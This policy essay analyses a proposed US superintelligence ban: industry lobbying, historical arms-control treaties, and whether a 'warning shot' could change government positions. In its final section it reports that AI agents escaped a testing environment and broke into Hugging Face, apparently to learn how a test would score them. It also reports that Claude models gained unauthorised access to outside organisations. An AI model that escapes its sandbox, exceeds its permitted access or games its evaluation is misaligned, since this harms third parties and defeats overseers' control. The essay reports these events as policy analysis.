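A weak transparency law still produces some transparency, but a ban that exempts defence contractors, or that lets a company certify its own model as controllable, might not prevent superintelligence at all. The industry wouldn't need to defeat the Sanders–Casar bill if it could rewrite the definition or attach an exemption for the few developers that could build superintelligence.

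Donors also have direct access to the president. The executives who met Trump in September had given more than $220 million to his super PAC and other projects of his, according to an analysis by the campaign group Public Citizen, cited by Common Dreams. Six of them signed his voluntary accord at the meeting, and Trump said afterward that the industry could police itself. He had opposed mandatory rules long before, so the donors may have been rewarding his views more than shaping them.

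Voters can still outweigh donors. NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, who said members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of going against voters than of the industry's spending. Voters are most likely to have this influence when a vote in Congress is simple and public, because few of them would notice a changed definition deep in a long bill.

### Who in the industry wants what

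Andreessen and his allies are at one end of the industry's range of views on a ban. Reuters quotes their group, Leading the Future, as opposing rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". A ban is meant to delay AI development, so the group would presumably oppose it more than any other rule.

OpenAI's position is harder to establish. Its executives have called for federal safety rules, and its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that the company has given nothing to any super PAC and that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, advised on setting up the network, and that people in AI policy think he picked one of its two leaders. OpenAI didn't deny this when asked. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers are helping to fund Guardrails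 Alliance, a group formed to counter the network their president funded.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide on the pace. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", as the news agency ANI reported. But Musk signed a call for a six-month pause in 2023 and founded xAI the same year, so his endorsement is weak evidence of what he will do.

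More than 1,100 employees have since signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Many of them presumably own shares that would lose value if development slowed, so their signatures are more convincing than those of people with nothing to lose. Fewer staff go further. In 2025, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a conditional prohibition.

Employees are powerful because companies can't easily replace them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. But they were restoring a chief executive under whom their shares had risen sharply in value. Refusing to train the next model could cost them a lot of money, whereas getting Brockman to keep his own money cost them nothing.

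No leading developer is known to support a permanent ban. Microsoft may have come closest to setting a limit for itself. Mustafa Suleyman, who led its superintelligence team, said in December 2025 that the company wouldn't continue with a system that might escape human control. That promise covers only Microsoft's own conduct, and the company can withdraw it. The purpose of Suleyman's team was also to build a superintelligence that people could control. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has said that superintelligence will be its only product, and a permanent ban would outlaw it.

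### The industry's case against a ban

Companies most often argue that if America stopped, China would win. A limit that also bound China, with reliable checks, would answer most of this objection, as it would Trump's version. Parts of the industry also act as though they were less worried about China than the argument implies. Nvidia, for example, has lobbied hard for permission to sell advanced chips there. The slogan "beat China" may also be losing its appeal. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that it hadn't resonated with voters where it needed to.

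The argument about lost benefits is harder to answer. If superintelligence went well and prevented half of the around 60 million deaths that occur each year, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. With more than eight billion people alive, a one-year delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to reduce it by nearly four points. Even a ban that eliminated a 20% risk of extinction would lead to more deaths than it prevented, on average, if it lasted longer than about 55 years.

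These numbers favor the industry's case, because they are calculated as if superintelligence were available now and leave out all the future generations that extinction would prevent. Even so, they show why the argument works much better against a permanent ban, which Sanders and Casar have chosen, than against one that ends when researchers solve the safety problem.

Some opponents also say that nobody can define superintelligence well enough to prohibit it. The changing definition in the Sanders–Casar bill showed that this is difficult, but companies have written contracts around terms just as vague. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, which at the time affected Microsoft's rights under their partnership. A similar panel could advise a regulator. A criminal offence that carries a prison sentence needs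 a clearer rule, which legislators could base on a compute threshold if they kept it up to date.

### Does pacing lead to a ban or replace it?

Amodei's essay could help campaigners for a ban. Politicians find it harder to dismiss the danger as science fiction when the people building the technology ask to slow down, and according to TechRadar this gives Sanders some of the credibility he needs. Evaluators working inside companies would learn things that inspectors would later need to know. American competition law may also push the companies towards legislation, since rivals that agree to hold back a product risk prosecution. A company that sincerely wants to slow down also has good reason to want a law that binds its competitors.

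However, voluntary promises can reduce the pressure on legislators. In survey experiments about environmental policy, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019) found that modest voluntary programmes by industry reduced support for government regulation. The two weeks after Amodei's essay fit that pattern fairly well. Trump and six companies signed the voluntary accord, and Congress passed nothing. Trump might have refused a law anyway, so the accord may not have prevented one.

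California's experience suggests a possible outcome between a ban and no regulation. The law that Governor Newsom signed in 2025 required some of what leading AI companies already did voluntarily. Limits on the pace of AI development could become law in the same way, at a level the companies find comfortable. Such a law would bind careless competitors and give a regulator experience, but it wouldn't set a point at which the leading companies had to stop.

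OpenAI has described gradually raising limits on AI's intelligence as safety methods improve. This would come quite close to the conditional prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence if an independent regulator decided when to raise the limits, but it would be a company policy if OpenAI decided. So the best test of calls for pacing is whether the people making them support giving someone else the power to refuse permission. Amodei's evaluators can report what they find, but they can't stop a training run.

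Pacing probably makes a temporary or conditional limit easier to pass and a permanent ban harder. It persuades officials and engineers who used to want no limits to accept some, and it gives politicians who dislike the word "ban" something respectable to support instead. DuPont eventually supported limits on ozone-damaging chemicals, but it could expect to sell substitutes, whereas a permanent ban would leave AI companies with no substitute for superintelligence.

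### Chinese companies and open-weight developers

If Xi decided on a ban, Alibaba or DeepSeek could do little to stop him. Chinese companies can't spend $8 million to defeat a politician, and they have good reason not to oppose the leadership openly. In November 2020, regulators halted the share offering of Jack Ma's Ant Group, which would have been the world's largest, less than two weeks after Ma criticised them in a speech.

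But they can influence what he decides, because officials rely on them for growth and technical advice. In April 2023, China published draft rules that would have made companies responsible for the truth of everything their chatbots produced. After businesses and scholars objected, the final version in July called for effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted research that companies didn't offer to the public. A similar exemption would undermine a ban, since a company could build a superintelligence without releasing it.

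Many developers that publish their models' weights are behind the leaders, so a freeze at the present frontier would let them catch up, but a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations would stop them too. The Sanders–Casar pause would also affect some of their users, because it covers changes to large existing models. That rule would be much easier to enforce against OpenAI, which keeps its best models on its own computers, than against thousands of businesses that have already downloaded a model.

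Free models also affect what kind of freeze the largest companies could accept. If OpenAI had to stop improving its products while others gave away models that were almost as good, its customers would leave, so it would have a strong commercial reason to demand that any freeze cover open-weight developers. Those developers would then join the opposition, along with the many small companies that build on their models and have no plans to create a superintelligence.

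## What do earlier agreements to give up dangerous technologies show?

Governments have adopted some international bans despite opposition from companies, generals and suspicious rivals. Eight cases since 1945 show a range of outcomes. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under international control while only one country had the bomb. The Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) show what two hostile superpowers could agree on. The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) each prohibit a whole class of weapons, the first without inspectors and the second with them. The Montreal Protocol (1987), on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had to overcome resistance from a profitable industry. Governments failed to agree on a binding UN ban on human cloning, although hardly any of them supported cloning babies.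 In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country that has them took part.

The table shows how valuable the great powers considered each technology at the time. It also shows how long the talks lasted, from the first formal negotiations or draft to the agreed text or deciding vote.

| Agreement | Military value of what states would give up | Who already had it | How others could spot cheating | What industry wanted | Shock beforehand | Length of talks |
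|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed) | Very high | The United States | An international body would own the uranium and run the dangerous plants | Private mining, which Baruch added | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 6 months to the deciding vote |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Modest, because underground tests could continue | Four nuclear states | Fallout and other signals that cross borders | Weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing | Fallout; the Cuban missile crisis | Nearly 5 years |
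| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | High, but five states kept their weapons | Those five states | Inspections of declared nuclear material | Reactor makers wanted exports and protection from spying | China's first bomb, in 1964 | About 3 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Low for Washington, higher for Moscow | The Soviet Union; the United States until 1969 | Intelligence and defectors only | Drug companies later resisted inspections | No single one | Under 3 years |
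| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Little, but high commercial value | Chemical companies in many countries | Production figures and air samples | No limits at first, then worldwide ones | The Antarctic ozone hole, in 1985 | 9 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Fairly low | The United States, Russia, Iraq and others | Inspections of stockpiles and factories | Protection for trade secrets and exports | Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s | About 12 years |
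| UN cloning ban (abandoned in 2004) | None | Nobody | No agreed method | Many researchers wanted to clone embryos for medicine | Dolly the cloned sheep, in 1997 | About 3 years |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | Very high | Nine states, all absent | Existing inspections; no agreed body to check disarmament | Little influence on the talks | None recent | Under 4 months |

### How the Baruch Plan failed

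In March 1946, a group of American officials and scientists, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that a new UN authority own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. They thought inspections alone would be too weak. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the plan to the UN. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Baruch changed the plan before presenting it. He returned mining to private companies, added swift punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto, and asked for a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. He told the UN that June, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead"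 (quoted in Williams, 2005).

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets at the start and the United States would have handed over its bombs at the end, so the United States could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then walked away. The Soviet counterproposal had the opposite flaw, since it required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months and left each country to punish its own violators. In December, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, according to *You need to know about the Baruch plan*, a 2026 post on LessWrong.

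Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin was set on having his own bomb and wouldn't admit foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted the bomb to defend Europe and expected their monopoly to last for years. In 1948, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following year. Officials who expect to stay ahead see little reason to make concessions, and they can be badly wrong about how long their lead will last.

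A superintelligence treaty could avoid Baruch's mistake about timing if both countries declared their chips and stopped large training runs on the same day. The two countries would also start out more equal, since an American lead of about six months in AI is much closer to parity than a monopoly on the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe list parity between the superpowers among the changes that might have made a deal possible in 1946.

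Other differences are less encouraging. Governments controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies lead in AI and sell it throughout the economy. The whole world had seen what an atomic bomb could do to a city, but there has been no such demonstration of superintelligence. A country that can reliably retaliate gains little from more nuclear weapons, whereas AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops bringing an advantage.

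Baruch's appointment also suggests a risk in using a hawkish negotiator to win over the Senate. His changes made the plan easier to sell in Washington but harder for Moscow to accept. Still, influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up, which would normally have sounded hopelessly naive.

### Deals that left the superpowers their weapons

Talks on a nuclear test ban began in 1958 and stalled over inspections. By early 1963, the United States wanted seven visits a year to check for underground tests, and the Soviet Union would accept three at most. That summer, the two countries and Britain left underground tests out of the treaty and finished it in under two weeks. Each side could detect tests in the air, under water and in space from outside the other's territory, so neither had to let inspectors in.

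The AI equivalent would be a limit high enough to cover only training runs too big to hide, such as 10²⁷ operations, the loosest limit compared earlier. Governments could agree on this much more easily than on the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. But developers could keep improving their algorithms with smaller training runs, much as the weapons laboratories kept improving their bombs with underground tests.

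Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would spy on their nuclear companies, so the United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian plants to inspection. A similar offer might reassure AI companies in smaller countries.

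In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Alliances explain some of that restraint, but the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped. However, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. A similar treaty for AI would let the United States and China continue development while preventing other countries from joining them. That might appeal to both governments, but it would not stop the two countries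 most likely to build superintelligence from building it. Scher and colleagues cite the nuclear treaty as a precedent for their draft agreement, but they acknowledge that it contains a threat that already exists, whereas they want to prevent one from arising.

Nuclear history is more helpful on the problem of defining what to ban. *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory for the Regulation*, a historian's essay from RWTH Aachen, points out that governments had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear work, and that they adopted the controls they could accept rather than the most foolproof ones. So the lack of an obvious line in AI needn't rule out a treaty, though a compromise on the line might not be safe.

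### One ban without inspectors and one with them

Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it. Germs act slowly and can infect the side that releases them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would also have helped poor countries more than a superpower.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its own programme, hiding much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments suspected the programme existed but had little proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

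The Soviet programme weakens the hope that whistleblowers would expose a secret superintelligence project. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, about as many as the upper end of Scher's estimate for the researchers who matter to frontier AI, yet it took 17 years for a senior insider to reach the West. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and in the stag hunt described earlier, that belief alone is enough to keep a state racing.

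The Chemical Weapons Convention took about 12 years to negotiate, largely because it had to set rules for inspecting thousands of chemical plants. Since it came into force in 1997, inspectors have verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, all that members had declared. American chemical companies helped design the inspections and then lobbied the Senate for the treaty. Few of them made weapons, the rules protected their trade secrets, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

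Negotiators of a superintelligence ban could copy the trade restrictions and the protection for secrets. They would struggle to win the same goodwill from industry, because the ban would prohibit what the leading AI companies are trying to make rather than a military by-product of their industry.

Inspections haven't prevented all cheating on chemical weapons either. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators found that its government used sarin in 2017. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of a site it suspects in another member's country, but none is known to have done so. Governments that negotiate strong inspection powers may still hesitate to use them against each other.

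### Why DuPont changed sides

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, questioned the science for years and fought new regulation. It cut back its research into substitutes when the Reagan administration made regulation look unlikely.

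In September 1986, DuPont called for international limits on CFCs. The scientific evidence had become stronger, and the company faced the prospect of American rules that wouldn't bind its European competitors. It also knew that substitutes would cost more, so customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs. Historians disagree about which of these reasons mattered most. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman still rejected a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Later that month, after a panel of scientists reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, the company promised to phase them out.

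An AI company could follow some of the same reasoning. If Congress seemed likely to pass the Sanders–Casar bill, OpenAI would have good reason to lobby for a treaty that also bound Chinese developers. But CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, while frontier models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. The nearest substitute for superintelligence would be specialised AI, such as systems that design drugs, which other companies could also sell.

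American leaders also had less need to trust other countries over ozone. A US government analysis found that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if no other country cut CFCs, because the benefits included fewer skin cancers among Americans. That resembles the version of the game in which racing adds so much danger that a state does better by stopping, even if its rival continues. Governments might come to see superintelligence that way, but nobody can measure the chance of losing control of a system that doesn't yet exist the way scientists could measure the loss of ozone.

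The Montreal Protocol at first required only a 50% cut in CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Members later agreed to a full phase-out, and they can tighten limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that binds all members without each having to ratify the change. A similar rule could make it easier to keep lowering a compute threshold, but it would be difficult to persuade the United States or China to accept limits that other countries could lower against its wishes.

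Cheating on the Montreal Protocol leaves traces in the air, which a hidden training run would not. In 2018, scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and other researchers traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again within a couple of years.

### Two ways for a popular ban to fail

In 2001, France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against cloning babies, and almost every government supported the idea. But the United States and others wanted the treaty to also ban cloning embryos for medical research. They argued that once laboratories could clone embryos, nobody could stop someone from implanting one. Britain, China and others wanted to allow the research. In November 2003, a UN committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the question, and a year later governments gave up on a treaty. The General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration instead in 2005.

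Supporters of a superintelligence ban face the same choice. Many governments might sign a narrow agreement. A broader one, like the MIRI draft, would be stronger but would lose governments that want the restricted research for other reasons.

*From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a paper on superintelligence and legal personality, lists human cloning, biological weapons and chemical weapons among the red lines that have worked. Nobody is known to have cloned a baby, and dozens of countries forbid it by law. But cloning is dangerous for the child and offers no military or commercial advantage, so few people had much reason to try. The paper also warns that prohibition alone seldom stops a technology from spreading.

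Negotiators finished the 2017 nuclear ban treaty in under four months, partly because the nine nuclear states, which had the most to lose, stayed away. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part, voted against the treaty. *Changing History*, a study of arms control since the Cold War, finds that small states and campaign groups have started most humanitarian arms agreements, while the strongest military powers have been the most reluctant to restrict conventional weapons. Supporters of the nuclear ban hope to stigmatize nuclear weapons over time, but no nuclear state has joined so far. A coalition of middle powers therefore shouldn't count on stigma to bring the United States and China into a ban on superintelligence.

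### Does military value explain the results?

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) study past arms control for lessons about AI. They argue that success depends on a weapon's military value compared with how horrible people think it is, and on whether political conditions make a deal feasible. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof also finds that countries tend to resist banning weapons that have proved useful (summarised in CNAS, 2022).

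The eight cases mostly fit, since no great power in them gave up a weapon it considered essential. The Americans gave up biological weapons but kept nuclear ones, and the test ban let both superpowers go on improving their arsenals. The Soviet government seems to have valued biological weapons more than the Americans did, and it secretly kept them. An agreement can still fail when governments place little value on the technology, as the cloning treaty did.

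An older case is even more worrying for a temporary ban. In 1899, the great powers agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, when nobody could do it accurately. By the time they considered renewing the ban in 1907, flying machines had improved, and Germany, France and Russia were among the countries that didn't sign. The First World War then brought the first major use of aerial bombardment, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*. Governments might likewise accept a ban on superintelligence while the technology seems far off and abandon the ban when the technology comes within reach.

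Scher and colleagues cite a more hopeful precedent, the 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. But armies could still use lasers to aim weapons and measure distances, so they gave up very little.

The best counterexample may be the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defences. A country that could stop incoming missiles would be safer if its rival did nothing, but the rival would probably build more missiles, and both might end up less safe. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's supporters managed to serve the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side all at once. A superintelligence treaty might need the same mixture of aims. For example, an American senator could support it to keep China behind, while a Chinese official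 could support it to stop the United States from getting further ahead.

The ABM Treaty is only a partial exception, because missile defences didn't work very well in 1972 and the United States withdrew in 2002 to build better ones.

The potential benefits of superintelligence are far greater than those of missile defences were, and judging by this record, that counts heavily against a ban. Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, whereas the strategic value of AI grows continuously. If so, every extra month of development would bring some advantage, and governments would have no natural stopping point.

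A superintelligence might destroy the country that built it, a danger that few earlier weapons posed. Before the first atomic test, American physicists considered whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that it couldn't, and went ahead. AI developers have no comparable calculation showing that a superintelligence wouldn't cause a catastrophe.

Governments don't always give up a technology that endangers their own people. After an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens, the government covered up the cause and continued its biological weapons programme for more than a decade. But the deaths were few enough for a dictatorship to tolerate, and no Soviet leader thought anthrax might end his rule.

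How useful a weapon seems also depends partly on judgement. The United States had worked on germ weapons for more than 25 years, and trials in the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that they could work over large areas. Yet Nixon's review concluded within months that the country could do without them. In the game, a leader who thinks catastrophe likely enough has nothing to gain even from winning alone, and would see superintelligence roughly as Nixon saw germ weapons. The historical pattern therefore doesn't rule out a ban, but it suggests that leaders would have to stop wanting superintelligence before they signed one.

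### How long agreements take, and how they end

Long talks would be a bigger problem for AI than they were for chemical weapons. If efficiency tripled every year, as discussed earlier, a compute threshold would lose most of its effect in three years, roughly the time governments spent negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After 12 years, the length of the chemical weapons talks, a single H100 could train in about an hour a model as capable as one that took 10²⁴ operations when talks began. Progress is unlikely to be that steady for so long, but a specific threshold proposed at the start of talks might well be obsolete by the time governments signed.

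The quickest successful talks built on earlier work. Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in nine months, but they had already agreed on a framework treaty in 1985, and a limited number of companies made CFCs. Negotiators reached agreement on the test ban in days, after years of argument over inspections. This strengthens the case for middle powers to work on definitions and monitoring before the United States and China are ready to negotiate.

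Agreeing on how a ban would end may be harder still. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* surveys treaties from the interwar naval limits to the Paris Agreement and finds none that specifies conditions under which it would stop applying entirely. The conditional prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence therefore has no clear precedent.

The paper instead recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation works out when development can safely resume. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave early with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial model, since it had an initial term of 25 years and its members then made it permanent. But its exit clause has caused trouble, as the UN doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate.

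Arms control is also in poor shape. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and observation flights had already collapsed when Russia stopped sharing data under New START in 2023. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

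Moscow and Washington had opposed aims throughout the Cold War and still agreed on the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ABM Treaty. Trachtenberg (2025) therefore goes too far in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* when he argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and China and Russia want to change it. But each of those treaties dealt with a danger that both governments already recognised.

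### Few cases, and not a random sample

Eight cases can't support a firm rule, and choosing different ones would have suggested different conclusions. Famous treaties are easier to find than weapons that nobody tried to ban. Coe and Vaynman call arms control exceedingly rare, so a list made mostly of agreements overstates how often states cooperate. The list also leaves out successful cheating, because an undetected violation looks the same as compliance.

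The record of compliance also overstates how much these agreements changed what states did. In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often keep agreements because they mainly sign ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. American compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention fits this argument well, since Nixon had already ended the US biological weapons programme.

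The evidence that great powers won't give up what they value most is also weaker than it looks. They did not give up nuclear weapons after the Baruch Plan, the disarmament pledge in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, or the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Even if these were three independent tests, and such efforts succeeded 63% of the time, three failures in a row would still happen about one time in 20. But all three concern the same weapon and several of the same countries, so together they amount to little more than one test.

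Zaidi and Dafoe similarly advise readers of their study to learn from how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions rather than from the plan's failure alone, because one large shock in the 1940s might have changed the outcome. They also have better records from the American side than from the Soviet one.

Researchers may also be relying too heavily on nuclear history. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that nuclear-style governance suits AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build, and dependent on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain would be more like genetic engineering. Superintelligence probably belongs in the first group as long as it requires enormous data centres. If better algorithms made it affordable for a small laboratory, the nuclear treaties would offer much less guidance.

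## Would a warning shot change governments' positions?

Most of the successful agreements in the previous section followed a shock, such as the Cuban missile crisis or the discovery of the ozone hole. But other shocks didn't produce agreements. The Baruch Plan failed even though it was presented less than a year after Hiroshima, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep didn't lead to a treaty on cloning. Some supporters of a superintelligence ban still hope for a warning shot, meaning an AI incident serious enough to alarm governments but not so serious that they can no longer respond. Several incidents in 2026 were candidates, but by early December none had led to a binding limit on AI development.

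### How a shock becomes a law

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, argued in 1984 that policymaking involves three streams that usually run separately. The first is the problems competing for officials' attention, and the second is the solutions that experts and campaigners have already worked out. The third is political, and depends on who holds power and what they think the public wants. When the three come together, a policy window opens and a new law becomes possible for a while. A disaster can be what Kingdon called a focusing event, which opens a window by forcing officials to notice a problem.

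Thomas Birkland later gave the term a narrower meaning. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his 1997 definition of a potential focusing event. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, and affects a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. It is called "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention it will get.

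Attention isn't enough to change a law. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, but the cause of the spill was obvious and Congress had been debating oil-spill legislation for years. School shootings also get enormous attention but seldom change American law, because opposing groups promote their own explanations and remedies. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) likewise found that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after a disaster.

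In a later conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) writes that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but don't create new policies by themselves. Campaigners need to act while people are still alarmed. Opponents benefit from delay, because attention eventually turns to what the remedy would cost. A superintelligence ban would cost some very rich companies a great deal, so its opponents would have an unusually strong reason to delay it.

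### Cuba and Covid

In September 1961, the United States and Britain proposed banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere without requiring inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal, and the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept a few inspections. In July 1963 he withdrew that offer but accepted a limited ban much like the one he had rejected. Negotiators then completed the treaty in only ten days, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*.

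The two governments also set up a hotline between their leaders in June 1963. This wasn't a new idea either. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force* traces the preliminary discussions back to 1954.

The crisis frightened both leaders and made them readier to accept ideas that diplomats had already worked out. Public anger about fallout was pushing them the same way. But the crisis didn't settle the argument over inspections, and Kennedy won his generals' support by promising vigorous underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. Even after coming close to nuclear war, the two governments chose a limit that let them keep improving their weapons.

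Covid-19 killed millions of people, and many observers expected it to bring strict rules on gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make a virus more dangerous or more contagious. DeLeo and colleagues argue that the pandemic doesn't fit Birkland's definition well, because it developed gradually, affected the whole world and didn't surprise experts. American intelligence agencies also disagreed about whether the virus came from a laboratory or an animal, so supporters of tighter rules couldn't point to a failure that was generally accepted as the cause.

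American policy changed slowly. In 2023, the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, asked the health department to define more clearly which experiments need special review. The department still hadn't done so by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). A stricter policy from the Biden administration was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it the day before. They had 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), but took almost 15 months.

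The new policy, released on 28 July 2026, forbids federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. Covid therefore probably contributed to a prohibition, but the prohibition took more than six years, covers one country and works by withdrawing money. The United States had already paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014. An AI disaster with a disputed cause could easily have an equally slow and partial effect.

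### From Hugging Face to Jacob Coxon

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted to a "significant security incident" on 22 July, according to DW. METR, which tests AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would score them.

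Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for AI developers, told Fortune (2026) that the attack was unintended, caused real harm and had "no human in the loop". Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, called it "a clear warning shot".

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations since April. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, pointed out in an article published by his office that OpenAI's agents had found their own way onto the internet, whereas a contractor had mistakenly given Claude access.

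The warning that reached the most people came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced on 8 September that he had left Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that AI developers genuinely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post got more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

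Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, before he owned any of its shares. He told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that it would as the pressure grew. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

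A resignation harms nobody, so it isn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense. It is closer to what Kingdon called a symbol, which catches on because it sums up something people already vaguely believe. Many people were probably ready to believe Coxon after a summer in which agents had escaped.

### What followed

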